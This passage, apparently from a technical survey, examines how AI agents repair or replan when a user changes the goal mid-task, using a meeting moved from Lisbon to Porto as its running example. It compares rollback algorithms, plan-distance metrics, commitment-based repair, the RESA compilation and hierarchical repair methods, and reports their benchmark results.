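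In the Lisbon case, the scan would pass over the search, the folder and the room, because none of them is compensable or irreversible while cancellation is free. It would stop at the flights. The algorithm would then cancel the tickets, send 12 corrections and cut the context back to the point where the agent had just reserved a room in Lisbon. It would not cancel the room, so the agent would have to notice for itself that it no longer needs the reservation. In their experiments, however, Zhai and colleagues class booking a venue as compensable. With that label, the scan would stop at the room and the algorithm would cancel it too.

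The algorithm cancels the flights before the agent has a new plan, so the agent may give up tickets that the new plan could have used, or find out afterwards that Porto has no room for 12. It would be safer to treat each cancellation as an ordinary action with a cost and let the planner choose whether and when to include it.

In the second stage, the published algorithm undoes the earliest action first, but exact undoing generally requires starting with the latest. For example, if an agent raises a budget from 5,000 to 6,000 euros and then to 7,000, undoing the later change first restores the original 5,000. Undoing the earlier change first sets the budget to 5,000 and then to 6,000.

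### An optimality theorem with a narrow comparison

Zhai and colleagues prove that the Revision Absorber chooses the best point to roll back to. Suppose the agent has completed *n* actions and rolls back to just after action *k*, so that it discards actions *k* + 1 to *n*. The cost is

*C*(*k*) = compensation for the discarded actions + work wasted on them.

The proof assumes that the first *k* actions fit the revised goal exactly when every compensable or irreversible action among them does. It also assumes that neither part of the cost decreases as the agent rolls back further. If the earliest conflict is at action *b*, the agent can roll back to any *k* from 0 to *b* − 1. By the second assumption, *k* = *b* − 1 minimizes the cost.

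The theorem compares only rollbacks to a single point, and every such rollback discards all the work after that point. Suppose the agent had bought the flights and then hired a speaker to join by video for 300 euros, with a 100-euro cancellation fee. The speaker is as useful for Porto as for Lisbon. The Revision Absorber would still cancel the booking because it came after the flights, and the agent would then have to hire the speaker again.

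An agent with causal links could undo actions selectively. It would check each completed action for conflicts, choose which ones to undo, and follow the links forward to find later actions that depended on them. Here is how the two methods would treat the Lisbon plan with the speaker added:

| Completed action | Revision Absorber | Selective undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Search for venues | Keeps the results | Leaves the results alone |
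| Create agenda folder | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Reserve a room | Leaves it reserved | Cancels it once there is a room in Porto |
| Buy flights | Cancels them | Cancels them unless the new plan uses them |
| Hire the video speaker | Cancels the booking | Keeps the booking |
| Email invitations | Sends a correction | Sends a correction |

Selective undoing never needs more compensation for compensable actions than the Revision Absorber does, as long as the total compensation is the sum of the compensation for each action and the agent correctly identifies which actions to undo. Every conflicting compensable action comes at or after *b*, and any action that depends on it comes later, so the Revision Absorber also undoes all of them.

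Identifying which actions to undo is the hard part. The database paper *Rewriting histories* addresses the similar problem of removing malicious transactions that the database has already committed. A complete rollback would also undo later good transactions, so the method backs out the malicious ones selectively. This is harder when good transactions relied on malicious ones, directly or indirectly. An LLM agent that doesn't record causal links could easily miss such a dependency and leave a caterer with an order for a cancelled room. Rolling everything back avoids that mistake and may be the better choice when the agent has done little since the conflict or has poor records.

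The theorem also leaves out the cost of the new plan, so the rollback with the lowest compensation and waste might still leave the agent with a more expensive way to reach the goal. In the flight example, a full comparison would have to include the train fares and the price of new tickets.

### What StreamBench tested

Zhai and colleagues tested the Revision Absorber on StreamBench, a benchmark they built with three tasks: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each task takes 12 to 15 steps with simulated tools. The main experiment divided 1,008 runs equally among seven methods, all using DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. A second DeepSeek model read the revised request, the agent's account of the outcome and the resulting emails, bookings and payments, then scored each run from 1 to 5.

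The table shows the averages for five of the methods. The other two were variants of rollback and scored 2.90 and 2.96.

| Method | Quality | Discarded actions | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Continue without rollback | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
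| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

The Revision Absorber came close to restart on quality and discarded far fewer completed actions. When Zhai and colleagues pooled runs from different models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality ran from 0.27 points in favour of restart to 0.05 in favour of the Absorber. They therefore found no reliable difference, but could not rule out a modest advantage for restart. The Absorber also used about 17% more tokens than restart.

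The timing of the revisions strongly favoured the Absorber. Zhai and colleagues wrote each revision to contradict the first compensable action and delivered it immediately after the agent executed that action. In the standard plans this was step 9, after eight steps that were either idempotent or reversible. Rolling back to just before the conflict therefore discarded only one action, while restarting discarded every completed action. The Absorber never had any valid later work to discard, so the experiment could not expose the theorem's main weakness.

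Zhai and colleagues varied the timing of the revision in a separate test, but used a scripted stand-in for the LLM. When the revision came about 90% of the way through the task, the Absorber discarded 1.28 actions on average and restarting discarded 6.67. When it came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the averages were 2.10 and 7.67. This test measures how far each method rolls back, but not how well a real model would recover. They did not test selective undoing in any of these experiments.

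Rollback helped most when the revision tightened a requirement, such as by setting a maximum budget. On those revisions the Absorber scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for continuing without rollback, presumably because the agent had already committed to something the new limit ruled out. When the revision only added a requirement, the scores were nearly the same, at 3.60 and 3.63 respectively. That fits the test at the start of this section, since an agent that can meet the extra requirement while keeping its existing work has nothing to undo.

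In a breakdown by reversibility ratio, the Absorber beat continuing without rollback only when 75% of the tools were idempotent or reversible; it tied at 100% and 25% and did slightly worse at 50%. This is weak evidence either way, because the breakdown may come from a different set of runs than the overall score. The four scores for continuing were 3.70, 2.78, 2.96 and 2.92, which can't average to the overall score of 2.78 unless every run was at the 75% level.

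The results were also less favourable with Claude Haiku 4.5. Over 60 runs per method, restart scored 2.48 and the Absorber scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the revision (2.08). Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a weaker model's difficulty in replanning after a rollback. Haiku scored 3.74 when it had the revision from the start, almost as high as DeepSeek-V3, so its difficulty seems specific to changing plans partway through. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may perform better with any of these methods.

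### When to ask the principal first

The Revision Absorber carries out its compensations without asking anyone. This is fine for deleting a draft the agent created, but riskier when undoing an action costs money or affects other people, because the principal may have asked for the change without knowing what it would require.

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent might ask for human approval before any action whose reversal cost has no acceptable upper limit. In the Lisbon case, that could mean asking before buying the flights. But approval to buy the tickets is not approval to cancel them. The user who wrote "Make it Porto" may have forgotten the 60-euro fee on each ticket, and might prefer the train or decide to stay in Lisbon after seeing the total. The agent should tell the user what cancelling would cost and wait for an answer.

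Undoing an action calls for similar care when it affects other people, even if it is free. Some guests may rebook their hotels as soon as they read a correction. If the user has clearly decided on Porto, the instruction probably covers telling the guests, and waiting would let more of them make plans for Lisbon. If the user wrote "Maybe Porto would be better", the agent should check first, because a second correction would cause more confusion than the original mistake.

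While it waits, the agent can hold off on the catering, look for rooms in Porto and reserve one with free cancellation. It should tell the user about any deadlines as well as the costs, since the free cancellation period on the Lisbon room might end before the user replies. If the user doesn't reply in time, the agent has to weigh the price of an unused room against the chance that the user still wants it.

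Undoing an action is itself an action, and it may be harder to reverse than the original. If the user changes the meeting back to Lisbon an hour later, the agent may be able to reserve another room for free, but it might not be able to buy 12 new tickets at 150 euros each.

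## Measuring how much of the old plan survives

Once the agent knows which completed actions it can undo, and at what cost, it can draw up candidate plans for Porto. In one, the guests keep their flights to Lisbon and continue by train. In another, the agent cancels those flights and buys new ones. Most researchers who compare plan repair with replanning measure how far such plans depart from the original by counting actions.

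### Counting actions

The standard measure is the count that Fox and colleagues proposed, known as plan distance. If π is the set of actions in the old plan and π′ the set in the new one, then

*d*(π′, π) = |π′ \ π| + |π \ π′|.

The smaller the distance between the old plan and the new one, the more stable the new plan is. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* notes that the word "stability" is an analogy with control theory. In control theory, a stable system responds to a small disturbance with a small change.

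The remaining plan in the Lisbon case has three actions: order catering, print badges and send joining instructions. Suppose the agent found a suitable room in Porto while it waited for the user to decide about the flights. If the guests keep their flights, the agent drops one action, the catering order in Lisbon, and adds five:

- Cancel the room in Lisbon.
- Reserve the room in Porto.
- Buy train tickets.
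- Order catering in Porto.
- Email a correction to the guests.

The distance is 6. If the agent rebooks the flights, cancelling the old tickets and buying new ones instead of train tickets, the distance is 7. The five completed actions are in both plans, so they don't affect the count.

These numbers depend on how the agent divides up its work. Here, buying 12 tickets is one action. If each guest's ticket were a separate action, the distances would be 17 and 29. The joining instructions count as unchanged only because the action's name leaves out the city. If the action were called "send joining instructions for Lisbon", the agent would have to drop it and add another, and both distances would rise by two. Neither distance includes the 720 euros the airline would keep if the agent cancelled the flights.

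### Order, end states and small substitutions

Plan distance doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, correct this by finding the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, as file-comparison programs do with lines of text. They count the actions outside that sequence and divide by the total length of the two plans to get the plan difference. If the old plan is A, B and the new one is B, A, the plan distance is 0, but the plan difference is 2/4, or 0.5.

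They also compare where the plans lead. They take every statement in the description of the world, count those that would be true at the end of one plan and false at the end of the other, and divide by the number of statements. If *D*ₚ is the plan difference and *D*ₛ the state difference, plan proximity is

*PP* = 1 − α*D*ₚ − (1 − α)*D*ₛ,

where α sets the balance between the two and is normally 0.5. Identical plans score 1.

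When the goal changes, which Patrón and Birch explicitly allow for, the second term penalizes any plan that does what the user asked, because the plan ends with a meeting in Porto. All the correct plans lose those points equally, but a plan that leaves the Lisbon room reserved scores better on this term than one that cancels it, since it ends closer to the old outcome.

Goldman and colleagues object to plan distance on another ground as well as order. If a delivery plan uses a different truck, the change counts as much as if it had replaced the truck with a vaporetto, a Venetian water bus. They prefer normalized compression distance, which treats each plan as a piece of text. If *C*(*x*) is the size of text *x* after compression and *xy* is the two texts joined together, then

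*NCD*(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

When two plans share most of their wording, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one, so the compression distance between them is close to 0. Moving the catering order to Porto adds 2 to the plan distance but changes only one word of the text. Compression distance seems fairer to someone who has to check the order, but it would be a poor guide to the effect on the guests, who would be in the wrong city if the agent got that word wrong.

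In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula and colleagues suggest a third alternative, which is to count the causal links that appear in only one of the two plans. Two plans with the same actions can differ by this count if an action supplies a condition to a different step. The Lisbon flights originally got the guests to the meeting, but in the train plan they get them to a railway station. Of these measures, this one comes closest to detecting a change in what an action is for.

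### Reasons to keep the plan similar

Checking a plan takes a lot of work, and a revised plan needs less checking if it keeps most of a plan that has already been checked. Talamadupula and colleagues give the example of a planetary rover, where mission controllers on Earth have to approve any change to the plan and the rover has to run mechanical and electrical checks. The planner's model of the world may also be incomplete, in which case a new plan needs further simulation before anyone can trust it.

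Other people may have arranged their work around the old plan, and the agent has to tell them about changes. In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula and colleagues link this need to a one-way count of the actions that the new plan drops, on the view that others only need to hear about those. They link the two-way count, which also includes added actions, to explanation, because a supervisor will want to know why actions were added as well as why they were dropped. The train plan and the rebooking plan each drop one action, so their one-way counts are equal.

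Observers may also find a familiar plan easier to follow. Goldman and colleagues write that radical changes to a plan confuse users when the disruption that caused them was trivial. Babli and colleagues add that such changes can make people feel they have lost control. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper tests them on people. Babli and colleagues call theirs an informal argument, and their experiments measure only the effect on other software agents.

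### Protecting commitments instead

In *Replanning: a New Perspective*, a short paper from the 2005 poster session of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argue that all these reasons stem from the presence of other people whom the planner left out of its model. Once an agent has announced its plan, it has particular commitments to those people. Keeping the plan the same is "a crude heuristic" for keeping those commitments.

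Their example is a traveller, Romeo, who is on his way to a conference in Los Angeles when he learns that the hotel has burned down and the conference is off. If he has arranged to meet his friend Bob there, a planner that preserves the old plan will keep the trip, and he will see Bob. But it would also keep the trip if he had no such arrangement, and he would travel to Los Angeles for nothing. Even with the arrangement, cancelling on Bob might be better than making the drive and paying for new lodgings.

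Keeping the new plan similar to the old one can also break a commitment. In a second version, the conference goes ahead, and Romeo plans a walking tour of the city and a noon meeting with Bob at the California Science Center. He forgets his comfortable shoes and will now walk at most 500 metres to any one place. If none of his other stops is that close to the science centre, he can't walk to the meeting and has to take a bus or taxi. A planner that tries to change as little as possible may not add that ride, and Romeo would then miss the meeting.

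Cushing and Kambhampati therefore represent each commitment as an extra goal with a reward for achieving it. The planner can give up a commitment if the reward doesn't justify keeping it, unless the reward is infinite. In the Lisbon case, suppose three guests have paid for non-refundable hotel rooms there for the night before the meeting. The agent could add the goal "these guests can use their rooms", which would favour keeping the flights and taking a morning train. Plan distance would not include the hotel rooms, because booking them was never part of the agent's plan.

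Measuring by commitments is difficult because the agent has to find out what they are. Cushing and Kambhampati assume that other people ask for them and that Romeo agrees. But the guests made their bookings without telling the agent, so it would have to ask them. The main practical advantage of measuring resemblance is that it doesn't require this information.

### Can similarity stand in for commitments?

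If similar plans usually kept the same commitments, the distinction would matter little in practice. Talamadupula and colleagues tested this. They define replanning as finding a plan for the new problem subject to constraints that the old plan leaves behind, and distinguish three kinds by their constraints:

| Kind of replanning | What constrains the new plan |
|---|---|
| Replanning as restart | Nothing from the old plan |
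| Replanning to reduce verification cost | A penalty for each old action that the new plan omits |
| Replanning to respect commitments | A penalty for each commitment that the new plan breaks |

They ran the same planner with each set of constraints on 48 simulated warehouse problems, with 1 to 12 packages to pack. The commitments were facts about the warehouse's workers and machines, such as a forklift holding a certain package or a tow-truck towing a certain vehicle. They counted every such fact in the old plan as a commitment, whether or not another agent relied on it, and gave each one the same penalty.

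The similarity constraints produced the plans most similar to the old one, but those plans generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made without reference to it. Talamadupula and colleagues give two explanations. The planner can't keep every action, and those it changes may be the ones that created the commitments. An action it keeps may also no longer fulfil its commitment, because the world has changed.

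This is good evidence that similarity is an unreliable substitute in that warehouse. It doesn't show how often the two conflict elsewhere, since the experiment covered only one domain.

### Counting shared objects

Babli and colleagues look for a compromise that an agent can use without knowing what others have planned. They assume that other agents mostly depend on things, such as a van being in a certain place, so they measure whether the new plan uses the same objects as the old one, and they call this measure plan commitment.

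One way to measure how far a new plan is from the old one is to compare their actions in pairs. Each object in the old action earns 1 point if the new action also uses it, or half a point if the new action uses another object of the same type. The pair earns another point if both are the same kind of action. Dividing the total by the number of different objects and action names in the two actions together, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the distance between the two actions. Each new action's distance from the old plan is its distance from the closest old action, and the new plan's distance is the average over its actions.

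In the paper's example, a truck that was going to deliver a package breaks down. The original loading action involved the package, a driver, a truck and a location. If only the truck changes, the action scores 4.5 out of 6, which gives a distance of 0.25. Averaged over all five actions, the commitment distance is 0.270 for a plan with a new truck and 0.457 for a plan with a new truck and a new driver. Plan distance is 10 in both cases because the truck appears in all five actions, so they all count as replaced.

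In a second example, minimising plan distance delays another agent. One agent plans to drive a van to a city, and another plans to use the van afterwards to reach a village. The first agent loses its driver, and the van turns out to be in a different village. The first agent could use a nearby truck, which takes five actions and has a plan distance of 10, or send a new driver to fetch the van, which takes nine actions and has a plan distance of 14. A planner that minimises plan distance picks the truck. Trucks can't use the village roads, so the second agent has to fetch the van itself and loses 368 units of time.

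Babli and colleagues then ran 20 randomised trials in each of three domains: deliveries, Mars rovers that share tools, and robots that unlock doors. In each trial, one agent's plan failed, and the researchers recorded how its new plan affected a second agent. The delays in the table are averages in units of simulated time.

| | Replanning | Plan-stability repair | Commitment repair |
|---|---|---|---|
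| **Deliveries:** trials in which the second agent's plan failed | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| First agent's delay | 35 | 54 | 134 |
| Second agent's delay | 416 | 746 | 95 |
| **Rovers:** trials in which the second agent's plan failed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| First agent's delay | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second agent's delay | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| **Robots and doors:** trials in which the second agent's plan failed | 13 | 13 | 0 |
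| First agent's delay | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| Second agent's delay | 333 | 333 | 0 |

Plan-stability repair protected the second agent only slightly better than replanning did, and in the delivery trials it caused longer delays. Commitment repair protected the second agent much better but left the first agent worse off. When the two agents didn't depend on each other, the first agent's loss sometimes brought no benefit.

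Babli and colleagues designed the domains so that one agent's changes would disturb the other, so we can infer little about ordinary tasks from the size of the benefit. They also used a different planner for each method, which may explain some of the differences. Their measure weights all objects equally, although they suggest giving more weight to the ones that matter to others.

The measure also has weaknesses when a goal changes. It averages over the new plan's actions, so it doesn't penalize dropping an old action, even if someone was relying on it. It can also rate an action that breaks an earlier commitment as close to the old plan. For example, cancelling a reservation involves the same room, dates and user as making it. If those are the action's three objects, the cancellation is only 0.4 away from the old plan.

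### A perfect score for the wrong plan

None of the action counts indicates whether the actions an agent kept still serve the revised goal. This table scores four responses to the message about Porto, comparing only what the agent does after the message:

| Response | Plan distance | Old actions dropped | Plan difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the flights, add trains, forget the Lisbon room | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
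| Keep the flights, add trains, cancel the Lisbon room | 6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rebook the flights, cancel the Lisbon room | 7 | 1 | 0.64 |

When the score measures how much of the old plan survives, the agent gets a perfect score by ignoring the new goal and ordering lunch in Lisbon as originally planned. It also scores higher if it keeps a room booking the user no longer needs, which leaves the user to pay for an unused room. Researchers avoid the first problem by comparing only plans that reach the new goal. The second problem remains unless the goal explicitly includes not paying for unused rooms.

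Restricting the comparison to valid plans doesn't help when the principal withdraws a requirement. Suppose the meeting stays in Lisbon and the user writes, "Forget the badges." In the STRIPS formulation, the agent removes "the badges are printed" from the goal. The old plan still achieves everything that is left, so it remains valid, with a distance of 0. A planner that puts stability first would therefore still print the badges, just as it would keep Romeo on the road to a cancelled conference. To avoid this, before the agent looks for a similar plan, it has to either use causal links to remove actions that have lost their purpose or attach a cost to each action.

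Even among good plans, the distance is hard to interpret on its own. A distance of 6 might be excessive if the user only moved lunch by half an hour, but moving a meeting to another city requires several changes. An agent can't tell whether it has changed the plan too much without a measure of how much the goal changed, which Goldman and colleagues also lacked. It can still compare plans for the same revised goal. If one plan reaches Porto at a distance of 6 and another at 12, the second contains changes that the user's message didn't require.

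### When the principal who approved the plan changes the goal

Most arguments for stability concern an approved plan that outside events then disrupted. These arguments weaken to different degrees when the person who approved the plan also changes the goal.

The argument from checking is much weaker after the goal changes. The user approved the old plan as a way to hold a meeting in Lisbon, and that approval doesn't automatically cover the same actions in a plan for Porto. Suppose the joining instructions say the meeting ends at five, which the user accepted because it left time for the flights home from Lisbon. If the guests keep those flights, they now have to take a train back to Lisbon first, and may miss the plane. The instructions still give the same finish time, so a user who reviews only the differences between the plans won't see the mistake. The agent would do better to point out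 which unchanged steps relied on the old goal.

Checks that didn't depend on the city remain valid. A printer that could produce 12 badges for Lisbon can produce them for Porto. Approval from someone else may also stand. If the finance department set a limit on the travel budget, that limit still applies after the user changes the city.

The argument from other people's arrangements still mostly holds, because the guests haven't changed their minds. The user can decide to break commitments to them, and moving the meeting necessarily breaks some. But the user may not know about all of these commitments, so the agent should report the ones it knows of and prefer a plan that keeps those the move doesn't have to break. This is a reason to protect the guests' dates and hotel bookings, but not to keep old actions that nobody depends on.

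Familiarity matters less to the user, who has just asked for a change and would be more confused if the plan stayed the same. It is still a reason to avoid changes unrelated to the request. A user who writes "Make it Porto" would reasonably wonder why the agent had also changed the menu. Familiarity matters more to the guests, who didn't ask for the move and will first hear of it from the correction email. They will find the new plan easier to follow if it keeps the dates and the flights.

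## How plan repair algorithms work

A plan repair algorithm takes the old plan, the current state and the current goal, and searches for a plan that reaches the goal from that state. In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt show that most of these algorithms combine two operations: removing actions that keep the plan from reaching the goal, and adding actions until it does.

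### Removing actions, then adding others

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt give the example of a driver who is leaving for a meeting and finds a flat tyre. The driver can repair the plan just by adding actions to fit the spare wheel, and then drive as planned. But if changing the wheel would make the driver late and the meeting is important, it is better to remove the drive from the plan and add a taxi ride.

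Adding actions is ordinary planning, so any planner can do that half of the work. The template for the whole process is a loop:

1. If the current draft of the plan cannot lead to a solution, abandon it.
2. If it already solves the problem, return it.
3. Otherwise, either remove something or add something, which usually gives several new drafts.
4. Record what has been tried, to avoid going round in circles, then pick a draft and return to step 1.

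The hard part of plan repair is choosing which actions to remove. A plan with 20 actions has over a million subsets, so van der Krogt and de Weerdt's algorithm considers only groups of actions at the plan's edges. Actions at one edge rely on the starting state, while those at the other achieve a goal or produce an effect that no other action uses. The algorithm starts each group with one of these actions, extends it inwards along the causal links, and merges groups that overlap.

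For each group, the algorithm uses the planner's heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining work, to judge how hard it would be to complete the plan if that group were removed. Some heuristics can't score a plan with gaps, so the algorithm treats each remaining piece as a single action with the combined preconditions and effects of its steps. It then tries to complete the most promising partial plan by adding actions only. If it can't complete any partial plan, it removes larger groups, and it eventually discards the whole plan and replans.

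This algorithm can handle changes to the goal as well as to the world. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt tested it on over 250 problems made by changing the starting state or the goal of an existing problem, for example by sending a ball to room C instead of room A. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases. When the change only added packages to deliver, the algorithm could keep the whole plan and solve a small extra problem.

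The repaired plans were slightly longer, and one of the paper's examples shows why. A robot plans to pick up a ball in room A, move to room B and drop it there, but the goal changes to room C. If the algorithm keeps those three actions, it has to add three more: pick up the ball in B, move to C and drop it. If it removes them, it has to add four, because the rest of the plan leaves the robot in B and it must first return to A. The heuristic counts only the actions to be added, so the algorithm keeps the original three. The robot then drops the ball in B unnecessarily and uses six actions where four would do.

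That would be the right choice if the robot had already taken the ball to B. The algorithm doesn't distinguish completed actions from remaining ones, so an agent that is partway through its plan should give the algorithm the current state as the starting state and only the remaining actions as the old plan. Otherwise, like PRIAR, the algorithm might remove a completed action from the plan without undoing its effects.

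Other systems follow the same template but differ in what they remove. GPG, the repair system that van der Krogt and de Weerdt used for comparison, keeps a beginning that works from the starting state and an end that reaches the goal, and replaces the faulty middle. If it can't find a replacement, it removes more of the plan on either side. O-Plan inserts ready-made repairs, such as a procedure for changing a tyre, but never removes anything, so it can't recover from some failures. An agent that could only add actions could buy train tickets to Porto, but it couldn't remove the lunch order in Lisbon from its plan.

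### Local search from the old plan

LPG-adapt, which Fox and colleagues built on a planner called LPG, mixes additions and removals instead of doing all the removals first. LPG edits a flawed plan until it has no flaws left and therefore works. A typical flaw is a precondition or goal that no earlier action supplies. LPG picks a flaw and compares small edits that would fix it, such as inserting an action that supplies the missing condition or deleting the action that needs it. It usually makes the edit that looks best, but sometimes makes another one to avoid getting stuck.

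Because LPG can begin from any flawed plan, it needs little change to become a repair algorithm. LPG-adapt begins with the old plan and takes into account how far each edit would move away from it. Goldman and colleagues write its input as

⟨*F*, *A*, *I*′, *G*′, π⟩,

where *F* is the set of possible facts, *A* the available actions, *I*′ the new starting state, *G*′ the new goal and π the old plan. A replanner's input is the same without π. LPG-adapt therefore accepts a changed goal directly.

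The original version of LPG-adapt assumed that the change came after planning but before execution. To use it partway through a plan, Goldman and colleagues wrote a preprocessor that replaces *I*′ with the state at the point of interruption and removes the completed actions from π. LPG-adapt's input then reflects those actions only through the state they produced. For instance, it would show that the 12 guests have flights to Lisbon, but not why the agent bought them.

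Local search can be fast, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan it finds is the closest one to the old plan. It also can't prove that no plan exists, so if the user moved the meeting to a city with no free rooms, LPG-adapt would keep editing until it ran out of time.

### Making the nearest plan the cheapest

Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, guarantee the nearest plan by turning repair into an ordinary planning problem. They rewrite the problem so that a plan's cost equals its plan distance from the old plan, then pass it to one of the many planners that can search for the plan with the lowest total cost. This kind of rewriting is called compilation, and their version is called RESA.

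RESA replaces the original costs with these:

| Choice in the rewritten problem | Cost |
|---|---|
| Use a step of the old plan | 0 |
| Use an action that is not in the old plan | 1 |
| Use an old step more often than the old plan did | 1 |
| Give up on a step of the old plan | 1 |

Giving up is a bookkeeping action that changes nothing in the world. To make the planner pay for every step it leaves out, RESA adds a fact *d*ᵢ for each step *i* of the old plan, meaning that the planner has accounted for that step. The new goal is

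*G* ∧ *d*₁ ∧ *d*₂ ∧ … ∧ *d*ₙ.

The planner can make *d*ᵢ true by using step *i* or by dropping it. It builds the real plan first, then takes a free "switch" action, after which it can only drop the steps it hasn't used. The agent then deletes the bookkeeping actions and carries out the rest.

Saetti and Scala prove that the rewritten problem has a solution exactly when the original does, and that an optimal solution to it gives a plan at the smallest distance from the old plan. The number of extra facts and actions grows in proportion to the length of the old plan. A later variant of the compilation accepts several old plans and finds the solution nearest to any one of them.

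### The Porto revision as a compiled problem

In the Lisbon case, the agent passes RESA the three steps of the remaining plan as the old plan, along with the current state and a goal that puts the meeting in Porto and rules out paying for unused bookings. The cost of each candidate plan is then as follows:

| Choice | Keep flights, add trains | Rebook flights |
|---|---|---|
| Print badges | 0 | 0 |
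| Send joining instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Give up on catering in Lisbon | 1 | 1 |
| Cancel the room in Lisbon | 1 | 1 |
| Reserve a room in Porto | 1 | 1 |
| Order catering in Porto | 1 | 1 |
| Email a correction | 1 | 1 |
| Buy train tickets | 1 | – |
| Cancel the flights to Lisbon | – | 1 |
| Buy flights to Porto | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** |

The totals equal the plan distances, so the planner chooses the trains. Fares and cancellation fees don't affect this choice because RESA discards the original costs.

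An agent could keep the real prices and add a penalty for each change, which would make explicit how much the user is willing to pay for a familiar plan. Suppose the penalty is 10 euros and flights to Porto cost the same as flights to Lisbon. Rebooking then costs 720 euros in fees plus 70 in penalties, and the train plan costs the fares plus 60 in penalties. The agent would choose the trains if the fares totaled less than 730 euros.

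RESA accepts any goal, but like other methods that put stability first, it would still keep a step that prints badges the user no longer wants, because keeping the step counts as 0 changes to the old plan and dropping it counts as 1. If the agent deletes the step from the old plan before passing that plan to RESA, printing the badges counts as 1 change and leaving them out counts as 0.

Completed actions need even more care. Suppose the agent passes RESA all eight steps of the original plan instead of only the last three. RESA would treat buying 12 flights to Lisbon as a free action and charge 1 for leaving it out. The cost scheme doesn't record that the agent has already bought them. If the airline still had seats and the goal didn't rule out duplicate tickets, the nearest plan would include buying all 12 again.

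### How well the compilation performed

Saetti and Scala tested RESA on 666 problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition. They didn't change any goals. Instead, they altered each starting state by executing one, two or five random actions, then asked for a plan as close as possible to one that had solved the original problem. Each run had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many problems each planner solved with RESA and by replanning from scratch:

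| Planner | Problems | Replanning | RESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* without guidance | 318 | 118 | 189 |
| A\* with a simple heuristic | 318 | 125 | 234 |
| Delfi1 | 318 | 243 | 229 |
| LAMA | 348 | 247 | 263 |
| BFWS | 348 | 173 | 175 |

The two versions of A\*, a standard search method, benefited most. They explore the options with the lowest scores first, and with RESA those options follow the old plan. Delfi1, which won the 2018 competition's track for optimal plans, did slightly worse with RESA. Saetti and Scala attribute this to its slow preprocessing of the rewritten problems, which list every action separately for each combination of objects. The gap also widened as more random actions disturbed execution. After one, Delfi1 solved 82 of 106 problems with either method. After five, it solved 79 by replanning and 71 with RESA.

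Plans found with RESA were often much closer to the old plans than those found by replanning. In a farming domain called Agricola, Delfi1's plans were on average 5.67 actions away from the old plan with RESA and 30 away with replanning. In another domain, Caldera, the average distance with RESA was 0, so the actions in the old plan were still enough to reach the goal after the disturbance. The Caldera problems test whether a method keeps a plan that still works, but their disturbances are far milder than moving a meeting to another city.

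RESA is guaranteed to produce the plan nearest the old one only if the planner finds an optimal solution. LAMA and BFWS don't guarantee optimal solutions, and in these tests Saetti and Scala stopped them at their first solution. In Termes, a domain with very long plans, LAMA's plans were on average 1,160 actions away from the old plan with RESA, but only 605 away when replanning from scratch.

Saetti and Scala could compare RESA with LPG-adapt in only three domains, because LPG-adapt doesn't support actions whose effects depend on circumstances. In Agricola, LPG-adapt solved 16 problems and RESA with Delfi1 solved 14. LPG-adapt's plans were much further from the old ones, with an average distance of 126.5 compared with 14.5 for RESA. In Termes, both average distances were below 1, but LPG-adapt solved all 54 problems while RESA with Delfi1 solved only 35. RESA's guarantee was therefore valuable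 in Agricola, but in Termes it made little difference to the distance and left many problems unsolved.

### Repairing hierarchical plans

A hierarchical planner uses recipes called methods to split tasks into smaller ones. When a step fails, the planner can replan the smallest task that contains it and keep the rest of the plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* examines three recent algorithms for repairing such plans.

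SHOPFIXER uses causal links to find the earliest broken task. It also records the planner's search, so it can return directly to the decision that introduced that task and choose again. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the detailed plans for later tasks under the same method, which SHOPFIXER then has to plan again even if nothing was wrong with them.

IPyHOPPER doesn't record causal links. When an action fails, it goes back to the task that produced the action and tries other methods from the current state. It then simulates the rest of the plan and repairs any later failures it finds. It moves up to a larger task only when it has run out of options in the smaller one. This takes little preparation but can involve a lot of trial and error.

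The third algorithm, which the comparison calls Rewrite, is a compilation like RESA. It creates a new problem in which every solution must begin with exactly the actions the agent has already executed. It also changes the last of those actions so that its effects include the disturbance. A hierarchical planner then solves the new problem as usual.

SHOPFIXER, IPyHOPPER and Rewrite all keep the completed actions in the record, but only Rewrite requires the completed and new actions together to form a sequence that the task's methods could produce. Suppose a task called "reserve a room" has two methods. In one, the agent chooses a hotel, checks its calendar and books online. In the other, it finds a telephone number, calls the hotel and books by phone. The booking site goes down after the agent has chosen a hotel and checked the calendar. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER can treat the online method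 as a failed attempt and start the telephone method from its first step. Rewrite would reject that repair because neither method produces two steps of online booking followed by three steps of telephone booking.

The comparison proves that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFIXER can, because IPyHOPPER checks only the preconditions of individual actions, while SHOPFIXER also checks those of the methods that contain them. It also proves that Rewrite's possible repairs overlap with those of both algorithms but include some that neither can produce, because Rewrite can reinterpret the completed actions as the start of a different method.

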